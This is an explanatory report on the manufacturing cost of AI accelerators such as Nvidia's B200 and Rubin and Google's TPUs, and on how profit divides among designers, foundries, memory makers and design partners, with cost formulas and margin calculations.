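# AI accelerator margins, manufacturing costs and the division of profit between chip designers and fabricators

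## Who makes an AI accelerator and how each firm is paid

An AI accelerator is a chip module built to train and run artificial intelligence models. Examples include Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), and AMD and Amazon design others. All four companies design their chips and have other firms make them, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. A designer such as Nvidia then sells the finished module for several times what it paid to have it made. The gap is now large enough that people ask where the money goes and whether the manufacturers get a reasonable share. The answers depend on which firms take part, and there are more than the two usually mentioned, Nvidia and its foundry.

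### From wafer to module

The calculating part of an accelerator is made from a wafer, a disc of silicon 12 inches across. A foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints many copies of the designer's circuit on the wafer and then cuts them apart into pieces called dies. Accelerator dies are large, so a wafer gives only dozens of usable ones, according to *Methodology*, the notes to a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

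The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology that the foundry uses. Its label is a length in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. The labels are loose. For example, TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the leading foundry, markets the process behind the B200 as 4 nm, though it belongs to the company's 5 nm family. Some dies on any node are defective. Yield is the share that work, and the price of those dies has to cover the cost of the defective ones.

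The processor dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips piled on top of one another to feed the processor data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the dies and memory sit on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries short, dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections for a modern accelerator, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) treats CoWoS as a separate chokepoint.

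Packaging also has a yield, and failures at this stage are expensive because they can scrap a good processor die along with the memory already attached to it. At a hypothetical yield of 95%, each good module would bear the cost of about 1.05 sets of parts.

Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafer takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more. Whoever owns the parts during that time takes the loss if the sale falls through.

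### The money in Nvidia's chain

For Nvidia's accelerators that somebody is largely Nvidia. The company owns no chip factories and discloses its main suppliers by name in Nvidia's *Business*, a part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, the year that ended in January 2026. For a data center product the firms line up roughly like this:

| Step | Firms | What they supply | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
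| Design | Nvidia | The design, the software and the finished product | Server makers, distributors, cloud companies, AI developers |
| Logic dies | TSMC | Processor dies | Nvidia |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks | Nvidia |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Dies and memory joined in one module | Nvidia |
| Assembly and testing | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet | Boards and systems ready to ship | Nvidia |
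| Servers | Server makers, many of them Taiwanese | Complete servers and racks | Cloud companies |
| Computing | Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft | Computing time for rent | AI developers and other businesses |

Nvidia buys memory directly from the three makers, so that money does not pass through TSMC. Its raw materials inventory appears to reflect these purchases. In the report for the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed $6.6 billion of raw materials, up from $3.8 billion three months earlier. Epoch AI assumes that the data center share of such stock is mainly HBM not yet paired with a processor.

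Nvidia tells investors that when it is growing, it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums or put down deposits to secure future capacity. By late April 2026, its commitments for manufacturing, supply and capacity had reached $119 billion, of which it expected to pay $95 billion before the end of January 2027. Suppliers therefore get an assurance of sales that the price per wafer or memory stack leaves out.

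Nvidia sells whole racks to some customers and subsystems or bare modules to others. The firm that pays Nvidia is often not the firm that will use the chip. Nvidia estimates in *Segment Information*, a note to its fiscal 2026 accounts, that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Those Taiwan-based customers are mostly server makers, which build the modules into machines for an American or European cloud company and charge for the work. The cloud company therefore pays more for a server than Nvidia receives in revenue from it.

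### Gross margin, operating margin and markup

Profit percentages are easy to misread because the same sale gives different figures depending on what the profit is divided by. *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, a commentary on Nvidia from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, gives the example of a hypothetical chip that has about $6,000 of parts and assembly and sells for $30,000. The designer's gross profit is $24,000, which is a gross margin of 80% (profit divided by price) and a markup of 400% (profit divided by cost).

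Suppose research, sales and administration cost another $6,000 per chip. That leaves an operating profit of $18,000. The operating margin, which is that profit as a share of revenue, is 60%.

To get from gross margin to markup, write *m* for the margin and *P* for the price. Profit is *mP* and cost is (1 − *m*)*P*, so

markup = *m* / (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.8, the markup is 0.8/0.2 = 4, or 400%. Markup rises steeply at high gross margins, so an increase in margin from 75% to 80% raises the markup from 300% to 400%. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter ending in January 2026, so it was charging about four times its direct costs across all its products.

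A company's reported margin, however, differs from its margin on a single chip. Epoch AI counts the dies, packaging, HBM and smaller items such as the board and final assembly in the cost of a chip, but not servers, networking or cooling. A company's accounts cover everything it sells, as well as unexpected losses. In early fiscal 2026, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and purchase obligations for the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, after the US government began to require an export license for it. The charge lowered Nvidia's reported gross margin but did not affect the cost of making another accelerator.

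Operating margin is usually safer than gross margin for comparing a designer with a foundry or a memory maker, because gross margin makes the designer look more profitable by comparison than it is. Nvidia's largest operating expense is its staff. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees work in research and development, and their pay is deducted after gross profit is calculated. A foundry spends most heavily on buildings and machines, and accountants count most of the wear on those as a production cost, which is deducted before gross profit.

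### Two ways of buying

Nvidia sells a finished product at a single price that covers the design, software, dies, packaging and memory. It earns its margin on all of these, including memory it buys from SK Hynix.

A large cloud company can instead have its own chip made, as Google does with the TPU, Amazon with Trainium, Microsoft with Maia and Meta with MTIA. It normally hires a chip firm as a design partner to do part of the engineering and sometimes manage production. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Broadcom and Marvell's combined share of this business at roughly 95% (an ASIC is a chip built for one particular use). The same survey lists TSMC as the manufacturer for all four cloud companies, so their chips still depend on the same foundry and the same three memory makers, and the difference is in the profit added on top of what those suppliers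 charge.

The thickness of that layer depends on what the partner does. Creative Strategies' *Custom ASIC Is No Longer One Market* sorts the partners into five business models. "Full-scope orchestration" is at one end, with the partner running nearly the whole project. Back-end implementation, further down, involves turning a customer's logical design into a physical layout.

Google has used more than one arrangement, and they differ mainly in who buys the memory. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) describes a turnkey model in which Broadcom bought the HBM for Google's chips and added a markup of 15% to 20%. That is a gross margin of only 13% to 17% by the conversion above, but Broadcom earned it on one of the most expensive components in the module. Some of the markup presumably paid Broadcom for carrying inventory. Epoch AI points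 out that Google and Amazon hold no stock of finished chips because their partners hold it for them. A partner that buys memory months before delivery also ties up its own cash.

Google divides the work differently with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Google designs the compute die itself and buys the HBM, while MediaTek provides the die that moves data in and out. Counterpoint Research expected production of the first TPU on these terms to begin in late 2026. In November the news agency Cailian Press reported that Google was moving to buy memory for its TPUs directly. Its story, Eastmoney's *谷歌将绕过博通直接采购HBM 降成本需求或将压制内存厂商利润* (2026), cites an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that the change could save Google about $50 billion over the life of its TPU products. That sum includes lower fees to design firms as well as the markup on memory, so it is not the cost of Broadcom's memory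 service alone.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, played down such savings on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said Nvidia's margin was perhaps 70% and margins on custom chips were 65%, and asked, "What are you really saving?" But for a chip that costs $6,000 to make, a 70% margin means a price of $20,000, and a 65% margin means about $17,100. That 14% saving is a lot of money on an order worth billions of dollars.

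The two margins also apply to different costs. MBI Deep Dives objects that the partner's 65% applies to perhaps a quarter of the system's cost, while Nvidia's 70% applies to all of it. In its example, the parts cost $6,000 for either chip. The partner adds about $8,000, so the cloud company pays $14,000 to $15,000 for a chip that Nvidia would sell for $30,000. The partner's profit is then about 57% of the full price, and Nvidia's is about 80%.

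The newsletter does assume that the cloud company pays TSMC and the memory makers directly. That does not fit the TPUs that Broadcom supplied on turnkey terms, for which Broadcom did the buying of memory. The correction narrows the gap somewhat, because Broadcom earned something on the memory too. But a markup of 15% or 20% on memory is still a long way from one of several hundred percent on everything, and the objection to Huang's comparison seems to me<br>

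to survive it.

In exchange, the cloud company takes on its own costs, mainly for chip engineers and the software that lets models run on an unfamiliar design. These costs are about the same whether it makes ten thousand chips or a million, so this approach is worthwhile only for firms with demand on the scale of Google's or Amazon's. It also makes the designer's margin harder to observe, because a TPU that Google installs for its own use has no selling price, and any savings appear as lower computing costs elsewhere in Google's business.

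### Why Nvidia and TSMC are not enough

Memory makers share the proceeds from AI accelerators with designers such as Nvidia and foundries such as TSMC. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made up about half of the component cost of leading accelerators at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Treating Nvidia's manufacturing bill as TSMC's income therefore credits TSMC with money that mostly went to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and leads to mistakes about which firms have bargaining power. In this report, "fabricator" means the foundry and the memory makers together, and "foundry" means only the firm that makes the logic dies.

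Packaging may not stay with the foundry either. *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* (James, 2026) describes a reported booking for 2028 that would use EMIB, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. EMIB connects dies through small silicon bridges. But in April 2026 Counterpoint Research described Intel's packaging for a future TPU as still in qualification, with mass production no earlier than late 2027. If it works, a single TPU could combine a die from TSMC, memory from SK Hynix and packaging from Intel, with each company earning its own profit.

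ASML, a Dutch company, sells fabricators the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The price that TSMC or SK Hynix pays for each machine includes ASML's profit, so subtracting the fabricators' own profit from an accelerator's manufacturing cost still leaves ASML's profit in it.

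## What an accelerator costs to manufacture

An accelerator's manufacturing cost is what its designer pays for the parts and assembly of one more working module, including the parts in modules that fail. Nvidia does not publish this figure for its B200. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI, is about $6,400, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300.

This figure excludes research and software costs, because making one more module does not add to them. It also excludes networking, servers and cooling, but includes the fabricators' profits, because TSMC's margin is part of what Nvidia pays. According to Williams in *Nvidia's fastest AI chip ever could cost a rather reasonable $40,000*, Huang put the development of Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, at $10 billion. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell modules that Epoch AI assumes, that is $2,000 to $2,200 each, or about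 a third of the manufacturing cost, though the share shrinks as Nvidia sells more modules.

### The B200, part by part

The B200 has two processor dies of about 800 mm² each, roughly the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) traces the design to problems with TSMC's original 3 nm process. Nvidia had to stay on 4 nm, where it could not fit more circuitry into the same area, so it doubled the silicon area.

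A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if none were lost at the edge. But the dies are rectangles and the wafer is round. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies is

*N* = π*d*² / 4*A* − π*d* / √(2*A*),

where *d* is the wafer's diameter in millimeters and *A* the area of a die. With *d* = 300 and *A* = 800, *N* is about 64.

Many of the 64 dies do not work. If defects land at random with an average density *D*, the share of dies of area *A* that have no defects is e^(−*DA*), so yield falls as dies get larger. Epoch AI's central assumption for the B200 is a yield of 60%, which in this simple model means about 0.064 defects per square centimeter. At the same density, a die half the size would have a yield of 77%.

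Epoch AI prices the wafer at $17,000. A wafer holds 64 dies, and at a 60% yield about 38 are good, so each good die costs $443 and the two in a B200 cost $885. The B200's 192 GB of HBM costs far more, $2,880 at $15 per GB.

TSMC then joins the dies and memory using CoWoS-L, which connects them through small silicon bridges. Epoch AI estimates the charge for this at about $1,100. When a module fails at this stage, its dies and memory are lost too, and Epoch AI allows for a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. At 80%, each good module requires 1.25 sets of dies and memory, which adds a quarter of their $3,765 cost, or $941. Epoch AI does not apply this correction to the packaging charge, which it derives from good modules only, or to the board and power parts, which are added after the module has passed its tests.

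Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* gives dollar amounts for most of these parts, so the rebuilt figures can sit beside the published ones:

| Part | Calculation | Rebuilt | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two processor dies | 2 × $17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.6) | $885 | $900 |
| HBM | 192 GB × $15 | $2,880 | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | Inferred from TSMC's revenue | $1,100 | $1,100 |
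| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $3,765 × (1/0.8 − 1) | $941 | About $1,000 |
| Board, power parts, final assembly | What remains of the total | $500 | About $500 |
| Total | | $6,306 | About $6,400 |

The $500 in the last line before the total is a remainder calculated from Epoch AI's other figures, which partly explains why the totals match so closely. The individual lines are better evidence that the method is as described.

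### Which inputs matter most

The whole calculation fits in one line. Write *w* for the wafer price, *y* for the die yield, *h* for the price of HBM per GB and *q* for the packaging yield. The cost of a B200 is then

*C* = (2*w* / 64*y* + 192*h*) / *q* + $1,600,

where the $1,600 is packaging plus the auxiliary parts. Moving one input at a time across Epoch AI's range, and holding the others at their central values, gives:

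| Input | Range | Cost of a B200 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging yield | 65% to 95% | $7,390 to $5,560 | $1,830 |
| HBM price per GB | $14 to $17 | $6,070 to $6,790 | $720 |
| Die yield | 40% to 70% | $6,860 to $6,150 | $710 |

The HBM price affects the module's cost more than die yield does. The two look equally important on these ranges only because Epoch AI is much less sure of the yield. A 10% rise in the HBM price adds $360 to the module's cost, while a 10% fall in die yield, from 60% to 54%, adds about $120. Even if every die on the wafer worked, the B200 would cost only about $440 less to make, whereas doubling the HBM price to $30 would raise its cost to $9,900. The wafer price hardly matters. Using the median of $18,500 for a 4 nm wafer from Epoch AI's newer components dataset adds less than $100.

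Packaging yield has the largest effect because a failure destroys parts worth more than three times as much as the packaging. Yield is also hard to observe from outside, and Epoch AI's range for the loss, $420 to $1,700, corresponds to yields of roughly 90% and 69%. Yields were low early in Blackwell's production and have improved since, so the cost of making a B200 probably fell over time, even where the prices of its parts did not.

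Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for every uncertain input and calculates the cost. The spread of the results gives the range. Most of the values come from triangular distributions, which are defined by a lowest, a highest and a most likely value. Die yield, for example, ranges from 40% to 70%, with 60% most likely. Because 40% is further from 60% than 70% is, the average yield is about 57%. HBM prices are also skewed toward higher costs. Using the averages in the formula instead of the most likely values gives about $6,450, which probably explains why the rebuilt total is slightly lower than Epoch AI's.

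The method also narrows the range. The module would cost about $5,200 if every input took its most favorable value and $8,700 if every input took its worst. Extreme values rarely coincide when each input is sampled independently, as in Epoch AI's related work on supply constraints, but they may coincide more often in a real factory. A difficult new product could easily have poor die yields and poor packaging yields in the same months, and $7,300 would then be too low as an upper limit.

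### The packaging charge

The weakest number in the estimate is the $1,100 for packaging. Epoch AI had no price to start from, so it worked down from TSMC's revenue:

1. Take TSMC's revenue from advanced packaging.
2. Assign 70% to 85% of it to CoWoS.
3. Assign 63% to 70% of that to Nvidia, which is Nvidia's reported share of CoWoS capacity.
4. Multiply by between 1.0 and 1.3, because Nvidia's packages are large and complex and probably cost more per wafer than other customers' packages.
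5. Divide by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell modules, allowing for a packaging cost 25% to 40% higher on the B300, the later version of the chip with more memory.

Each range is fairly narrow, but multiplying them together widens the uncertainty. Even if TSMC's packaging revenue is exactly right, using the low end of every range gives a charge of about $800, and using the high end gives about $1,500. The adjustment in step 4 is a judgment, not based on a disclosed figure. Nvidia also kept making older Hopper chips during 2025. If the revenue includes their packaging, dividing it among Blackwell modules alone overstates the charge per module.

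The $1,100 estimate can be checked against the price of a CoWoS-L wafer, which Epoch AI puts at $17,000 in its components dataset. An interposer for the B200 has to hold two 800 mm² dies and eight memory stacks measuring 11 mm by 11 mm, or about 2,570 mm² before any gaps. The approximation used above for dies, with a 3 mm rim left unused, gives 13 or 14 interposers per wafer. That is about $1,260 per module if they all work and $1,570 if 80% do. The approximation is crude for pieces this large, but it suggests that $1,100 is somewhat low. Although this is the weakest assumption in the estimate of the B200's cost, using the higher figures would add between $160 and $470, which keeps the total within Epoch AI's range.

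### Checks against other figures

Nvidia's accounts provide a better test of the method, because companies record unsold chips at what they cost to make. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a reduced Hopper chip, of which $1.9 billion was a write-down of inventory. Epoch AI divided the $1.9 billion by its own estimate of an H20's cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports of the number stranded gave the same range, which implies a cost of $2,700 to $3,200 per chip. But Hopper's packaging was simpler and more reliable than Blackwell's, so the test has little bearing on packaging yield, the main source of uncertainty in the B200's cost.

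Epoch AI's estimate for the B200 is also within a few hundred dollars of an older, less explicit forecast. In 2024, before Nvidia had shipped Blackwell in volume, the investment firm Raymond James estimated that the B200 would cost more than $6,000 to make and that its predecessor, the H100, cost $3,320. Williams reported those figures, while Tom's Hardware gave the firm's H100 estimate as about $3,100. The forecast is not strongly independent evidence, because everyone in this field draws on much the same industry gossip about wafer and memory prices.

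Epoch AI and Raymond James agree less closely on the H100. Epoch AI puts the cost of the H200, essentially an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, at $3,480. The notes to its chip sales data estimate that the extra memory costs about $1,000, which leaves around $2,500 for an H100, a fifth to a quarter less than Raymond James's figure. Prices may have fallen between the two estimates, or one of them may be wrong. Either way, the move from Hopper to Blackwell roughly doubled the cost of a module without a change of process node. The increase came from more silicon, 2.4 times the H100's memory and a harder packaging step.

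### Google, Amazon and AMD

Epoch AI divides the cost of Google's TPUs into the same four categories (logic, memory, packaging and auxiliary parts). Its figure for Amazon's Trainium2 comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

| Chip | Designer | Estimated cost | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Nvidia | $3,480 | Nvidia |
| B200 | Nvidia | $5,700 to $7,300 | Nvidia |
| TPU v5p | Google | $2,300 to $2,900 | Broadcom |
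| TPU v6e | Google | $1,600 to $1,900 | Broadcom |
| TPU v7 | Google | $4,600 to $5,500 | Broadcom |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | About $4,000 | Amazon |

The last column matters when comparing these figures. The TPU figures are Broadcom's costs before it adds its profit, so they are comparable with Nvidia's costs but are not what Google pays. The Trainium2 figure is what Amazon pays, and presumably includes any profit its design partners, Marvell and Alchip, make on the chip.

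The v6e is newer than the v5p but costs less to make, because Google designed it to run trained models and gave it a smaller chip and less memory. The v7 costs almost three times as much as the v6e. The size of a module therefore explains its cost better than its release date does.

The TPUs, Trainium and AMD's accelerators are also packaged differently from the B200. They use CoWoS-S, the older version of the process, which has a single silicon interposer. Epoch AI models its yield at 95% to 99%. If the B200 had a packaging yield of 97%, packaging failures would waste about $120 of dies and memory per good module, compared with the $941 in the calculation above. Nvidia's larger module therefore increases packaging losses as well as spending on silicon and memory.

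Epoch AI estimates AMD's manufacturing costs in the same way and uses them to convert the company's inventory into numbers of chips. The MI355X has about $800 of auxiliary parts, the most of any accelerator in the dataset, compared with about $250 for the small TPU v5e. The MI355X's auxiliary parts cost nearly as much as both processor dies in a B200.

### Memory's growing share

Epoch AI estimated how spending on accelerators divides among their parts by multiplying the cost of each chip by the number produced, for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon combined. The table shows its widest ranges, which assume that one part's cost is at its highest or lowest while the costs of all the others are at the opposite extreme.

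| Part | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% (42% to 62%) | 63% (54% to 73%) |
| Processor dies | 14% (10% to 20%) | 13% (9% to 19%) |
| Advanced packaging | 19% (12% to 27%) | 15% (9% to 22%) |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% (11% to 21%) | 10% (7% to 12%) |

HBM's share probably rose, though its ranges overlap, so it might not have. If only the cost of HBM is uncertain, the ranges are 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%, which do not overlap. A rise also makes sense because designers were putting more memory on each chip, from 141 GB on the H200 to 288 GB on the B300.

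HBM accounts for 63% of cost in the dataset but only 46% of the B200's cost ($2,880 of $6,306). Part of the difference comes from accounting. The B200 breakdown lists parts lost in packaging separately, while the dataset counts lost memory as memory. Counting it that way raises HBM's share of the B200's cost to 57%. Most of the remaining difference comes from the B300, which had become Nvidia's main product by late 2025. It has 288 GB of HBM at the same price per gigabyte, and its packaging costs about a third more, so the formula gives a cost of about $8,500, of which HBM is 64%.

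Stockpiling may also have added slightly to HBM's share. Epoch AI's spending totals include memory that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Under its central assumptions, this memory accounted for about $1 billion of the $17.4 billion that the four designers spent on parts in the last quarter of 2025. Without it, HBM's share would be about two percentage points lower.

The four designers' spending on HBM rose from $12.1 billion in 2024 to $31.5 billion in 2025. Their spending on processor dies, which do the calculating, rose from $3.1 billion to $7.0 billion, and was about a seventh of the total bill in both years.

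### Rubin: module, superchip and rack

Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, went into production in 2026, when memory was scarce and its price was rising quickly. Published cost estimates for Rubin range from thousands of dollars to millions, mainly because they refer to different pieces of hardware. Mujtaba describes how these fit together in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. A Rubin GPU is the accelerator module, with 288 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory. A superchip is a board with two of these GPUs and one Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor. The NVL72 rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, along with switches, power supplies and cooling.

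The CPU has its own memory. Nvidia originally planned to give each Vera CPU 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory also used in phones, mounted on small replaceable boards called SOCAMM2 modules. This memory is part of the superchip and the rack but not the accelerator, which causes much of the confusion.

Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports an estimate of $38,902 for a superchip but does not name the analyst. Memory makes up $24,297 of that, or 62%. DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin成本拆解曝光 記憶體佔62%、SOCAMM2成本更勝HBM4* (2026) gives the same percentage and puts the CPU's memory at nearly $20,000, more than the HBM4 costs.

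However, the $24,297 memory total appears to leave out the HBM4 for one of the superchip's two GPUs. The total consists of $19,355 for the CPU's memory and $4,943 for HBM4, which Digital Citizen describes as the cost per GPU. If the $4,943 covered both GPUs, HBM4 would cost less than $9 per GB, well below the $14 to $17 that Epoch AI uses for the previous generation. If it covers one, the price is a believable $17 per GB, and the memory total is $4,943 too low.

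The B200 formula can help check whether the superchip total is also too low. This estimate assumes that Rubin again uses two dies of about 800 mm², now on 3 nm wafers at $20,000, that packaging costs as much as the B300's, and that HBM4 costs $17 per GB. A module then costs about $9,400 at a packaging yield of 80%, or $8,600 at 90%. Two modules and the CPU's memory cost between $36,600 and $38,200, which leaves about $700 to $2,300 of the $38,902 total for the CPU and the board. The total may therefore be about right and only the memory subtotal wrong. If so, memory is 75% of the superchip's cost. If the total also omits the second GPU's memory, the share is 67%. Both shares are higher than the published 62%.

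Brokers' figures for a whole rack are what the buyer pays, not what the rack costs to manufacture. PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* takes its number from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which called its breakdown a bill of materials, normally a list of what the manufacturer pays for parts. But the breakdown lists Rubin GPUs at $55,000 each, around six times what the module should cost to make. That must be a selling price, so the $7.8 million includes Nvidia's profit. At $38,902 each, the 36 superchips would cost Nvidia about $1.4 million.

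GF Securities, a Chinese broker, gives a lower figure of $2.1 million, which must be the cost of the rack's memory rather than the missing manufacturing cost of the whole rack. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026) presents it as the rack's full bill of materials, with memory making up 29%. TrendForce took the figures from Zafar's *NVIDIA Trims Vera Rubin Memory as HBM4 Prices Threaten to Eat 29%* (2026), which includes a social media summary of the broker's note. But 29% of $2.1 million is only about $610,000, and GF Securities puts the CPUs' LPDDR5X alone at $1.2 million. If the $2.1 million is instead the 29% spent on memory, the whole rack comes to about $7.2 million, which is close to Morgan Stanley's figure and, like it, apparently a cost to the buyer.

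| Object | Estimate | Source of the estimate | Whose cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU module | $8,600 to $9,400 | The B200 formula with Rubin's memory | Nvidia |
| Superchip | $38,902, possibly $43,800 | Unnamed analyst | Nvidia |
| NVL72 rack | About $7.2 million | GF Securities, corrected | Buyer |
| NVL72 rack | $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley | Buyer |
| NVL72 rack | $9.1 million | Bernstein | Buyer |

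SemiAnalysis prices every component of the rack in its *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* model, which it sells for $10,000.

The estimates differ most on memory. Tom's Hardware puts the LPDDR5X in one rack at $408,000, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that Nvidia paid $8 per GB in the first quarter. The superchip estimate implies about $700,000, and GF Securities estimates $1.2 million. Some of the spread probably comes from when each estimate was made, and some from whether it includes Nvidia's markup.

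Nvidia has since changed the design. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) reported in June that the company would halve the CPU memory on each superchip because suppliers had not allocated it enough memory for 2027. At the prices in the superchip estimate, this saves about $9,700 per board. GF Securities expects the LPDDR5X bill for a rack to fall to $586,000, which would cut the cost of the whole rack by about 8%.

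The change does not affect the accelerator itself, which keeps its 288 GB of HBM4. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein expects HBM4 to reach $53 per GB in 2027. The HBM4 in one module would then cost about $15,300, more than twice what an entire B200 costs to manufacture. Failed packages would also become much more expensive, and the formula gives a cost of $20,000 to $22,000 for the finished module.

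## The designer's margin over manufacturing cost

At $35,000, a B200 sells for about 5.5 times the $6,400 that Nvidia pays to have it made. Nvidia keeps the remaining $28,600 as gross profit, a gross margin of 82%.

Both the price and the cost are uncertain. The table gives the gross margin for low, middle and high values of each.

| Selling price | Cost of $5,700 | Cost of $6,400 | Cost of $7,300 |
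|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 81% | 79% | 76% |
| $35,000 | 84% | 82% | 79% |
| $40,000 | 86% | 84% | 82% |

The gross margin stays between 76% and 86%. The markup is much less certain, ranging from about 310% to 600%. Epoch AI rounds the margin to about 80%, and the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure.

### How good the price evidence is

The $35,000 figure is the midpoint of a range that Huang gave in a single remark. Soon after Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, he told CNBC that the chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*, he later added that the price would vary because Nvidia would not be selling just the chip. Nvidia's website offered complete B200 systems but no separate cards or modules, so there was no list price to compare with his range.

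It is also unclear whether Nvidia receives all of the $35,000. Its partners had sold the H100 for the same $30,000 to $40,000 a year earlier, at the height of the shortage, and a partner's price includes the partner's profit. If Huang meant a partner's price, and the partner adds 10%, Nvidia receives $31,800 of the $35,000 and its margin is 80%.

The H100 gives some reason to suspect that Nvidia receives less than its partners charge. In March 2024 Patel and colleagues put the chip's gross margin above 85%. With a manufacturing cost of $2,500 to $3,300, an 85% margin requires a price of only $17,000 to $22,000. Either the true margin was well above 85%, or Nvidia received much less than its partners charged. The same analysts joked that the B in Blackwell stood for "Benevolence", because they thought its pricing would surprise many people. An 82% margin on the B200 would fit that view, since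 it is slightly below their H100 figure.

Nvidia's revenue allows a rough check on Huang's price range. Alpha Spread, an investment data site, lists data center revenue of $51 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, including $8.2 billion from networking. That leaves about $43 billion for accelerators and the systems around them. If Nvidia shipped Epoch AI's 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell modules over a year, and a quarter of them in those three months, it took in $34,000 to $38,000 per module. Sales were growing fast, so the quarter's share was probably larger. At 30% of the year's total, the figure drops to between $29,000 and $32,000. These amounts also include CPUs, boards and some older chips, which suggests that the module alone sold for near the bottom of Huang's range, or even below it.

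Rack prices suggest a figure closer to the middle. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives Morgan Stanley's estimates for two generations of rack, each with 72 GPUs. The bank expects Nvidia to charge $55,000 for each Rubin GPU and $5,000 for each Vera CPU in a $7.8 million rack. About $2 million of that price is for memory and storage outside the GPUs. The GPUs cost $3.96 million, or about 68% of the remaining $5.8 million or so.

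The older rack, the GB300 NVL72, costs about $4 million, including roughly $370,000 for memory. If accelerators also make up 68% of the remainder, each B300 sells for about $34,000. The 68% is an assumption, and Nvidia may have changed how it divides the price between chips and everything else. Still, the whole rack costs only $55,600 per accelerator, so a B300 price far above $40,000 would leave very little for the other parts.

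The evidence supports $35,000 as a reasonable estimate of the B200's price, though it may be somewhat high. The margin would still be large at a lower price, since Nvidia's gross margin on a B200 would fall below 75% only if the chip sold for less than $25,600.

Rubin's $55,000 price is a bank's estimate of what Nvidia plans to charge large cloud companies, though the headline of the article reporting it gives $50,000. With a manufacturing cost of $8,600 to $9,400, the module's gross margin is 83% to 84% at the higher price and 81% to 83% at the lower one, about the same as for the B200. If HBM4 memory reaches the price Bernstein forecasts for 2027, the module's manufacturing cost would rise to $20,000 to $22,000, and its margin at a $55,000 price would fall to 60% to 64%.

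### From one module to Nvidia's accounts

In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, about seven percentage points below the estimated margin on a B200. Its revenue was $115.8 billion, of which $29.2 billion covered direct costs and $86.6 billion was gross profit.

| Quarter ending | October 2025 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | $115.8 billion |
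| Gross margin | 73.4% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Operating expenses | $5.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Operating income | $36.0 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Operating margin | 63% | 66% | 67% |

Nvidia's gross margin for the October 2026 quarter was slightly above its forecast of 74%, but the company expects a lower margin in the following quarter. Its operating margin rose over the year mostly because revenue doubled while operating expenses grew by 57%.

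Products outside the data center, such as graphics cards for games, explain a small part of the seven points. They brought in $8.2 billion, or 7% of revenue. S&P Global (2026) put the gross margin on gaming products at 58.5% in the previous quarter. If everything outside the data center earned that margin, the data center business earned about 76.0%, and the other products lowered the company's margin by just over one point.

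Some of the remaining gap may come from comparing the accounts with the wrong chip. By late 2025 Nvidia was mainly selling the B300, which costs about $8,500 to make. If it sold for $35,000, its gross margin would be 76%, the same as the estimate for the whole data center business. Nvidia may well charge more for a B300 than for a B200, but it would have to charge about $46,500 to earn an 82% margin.

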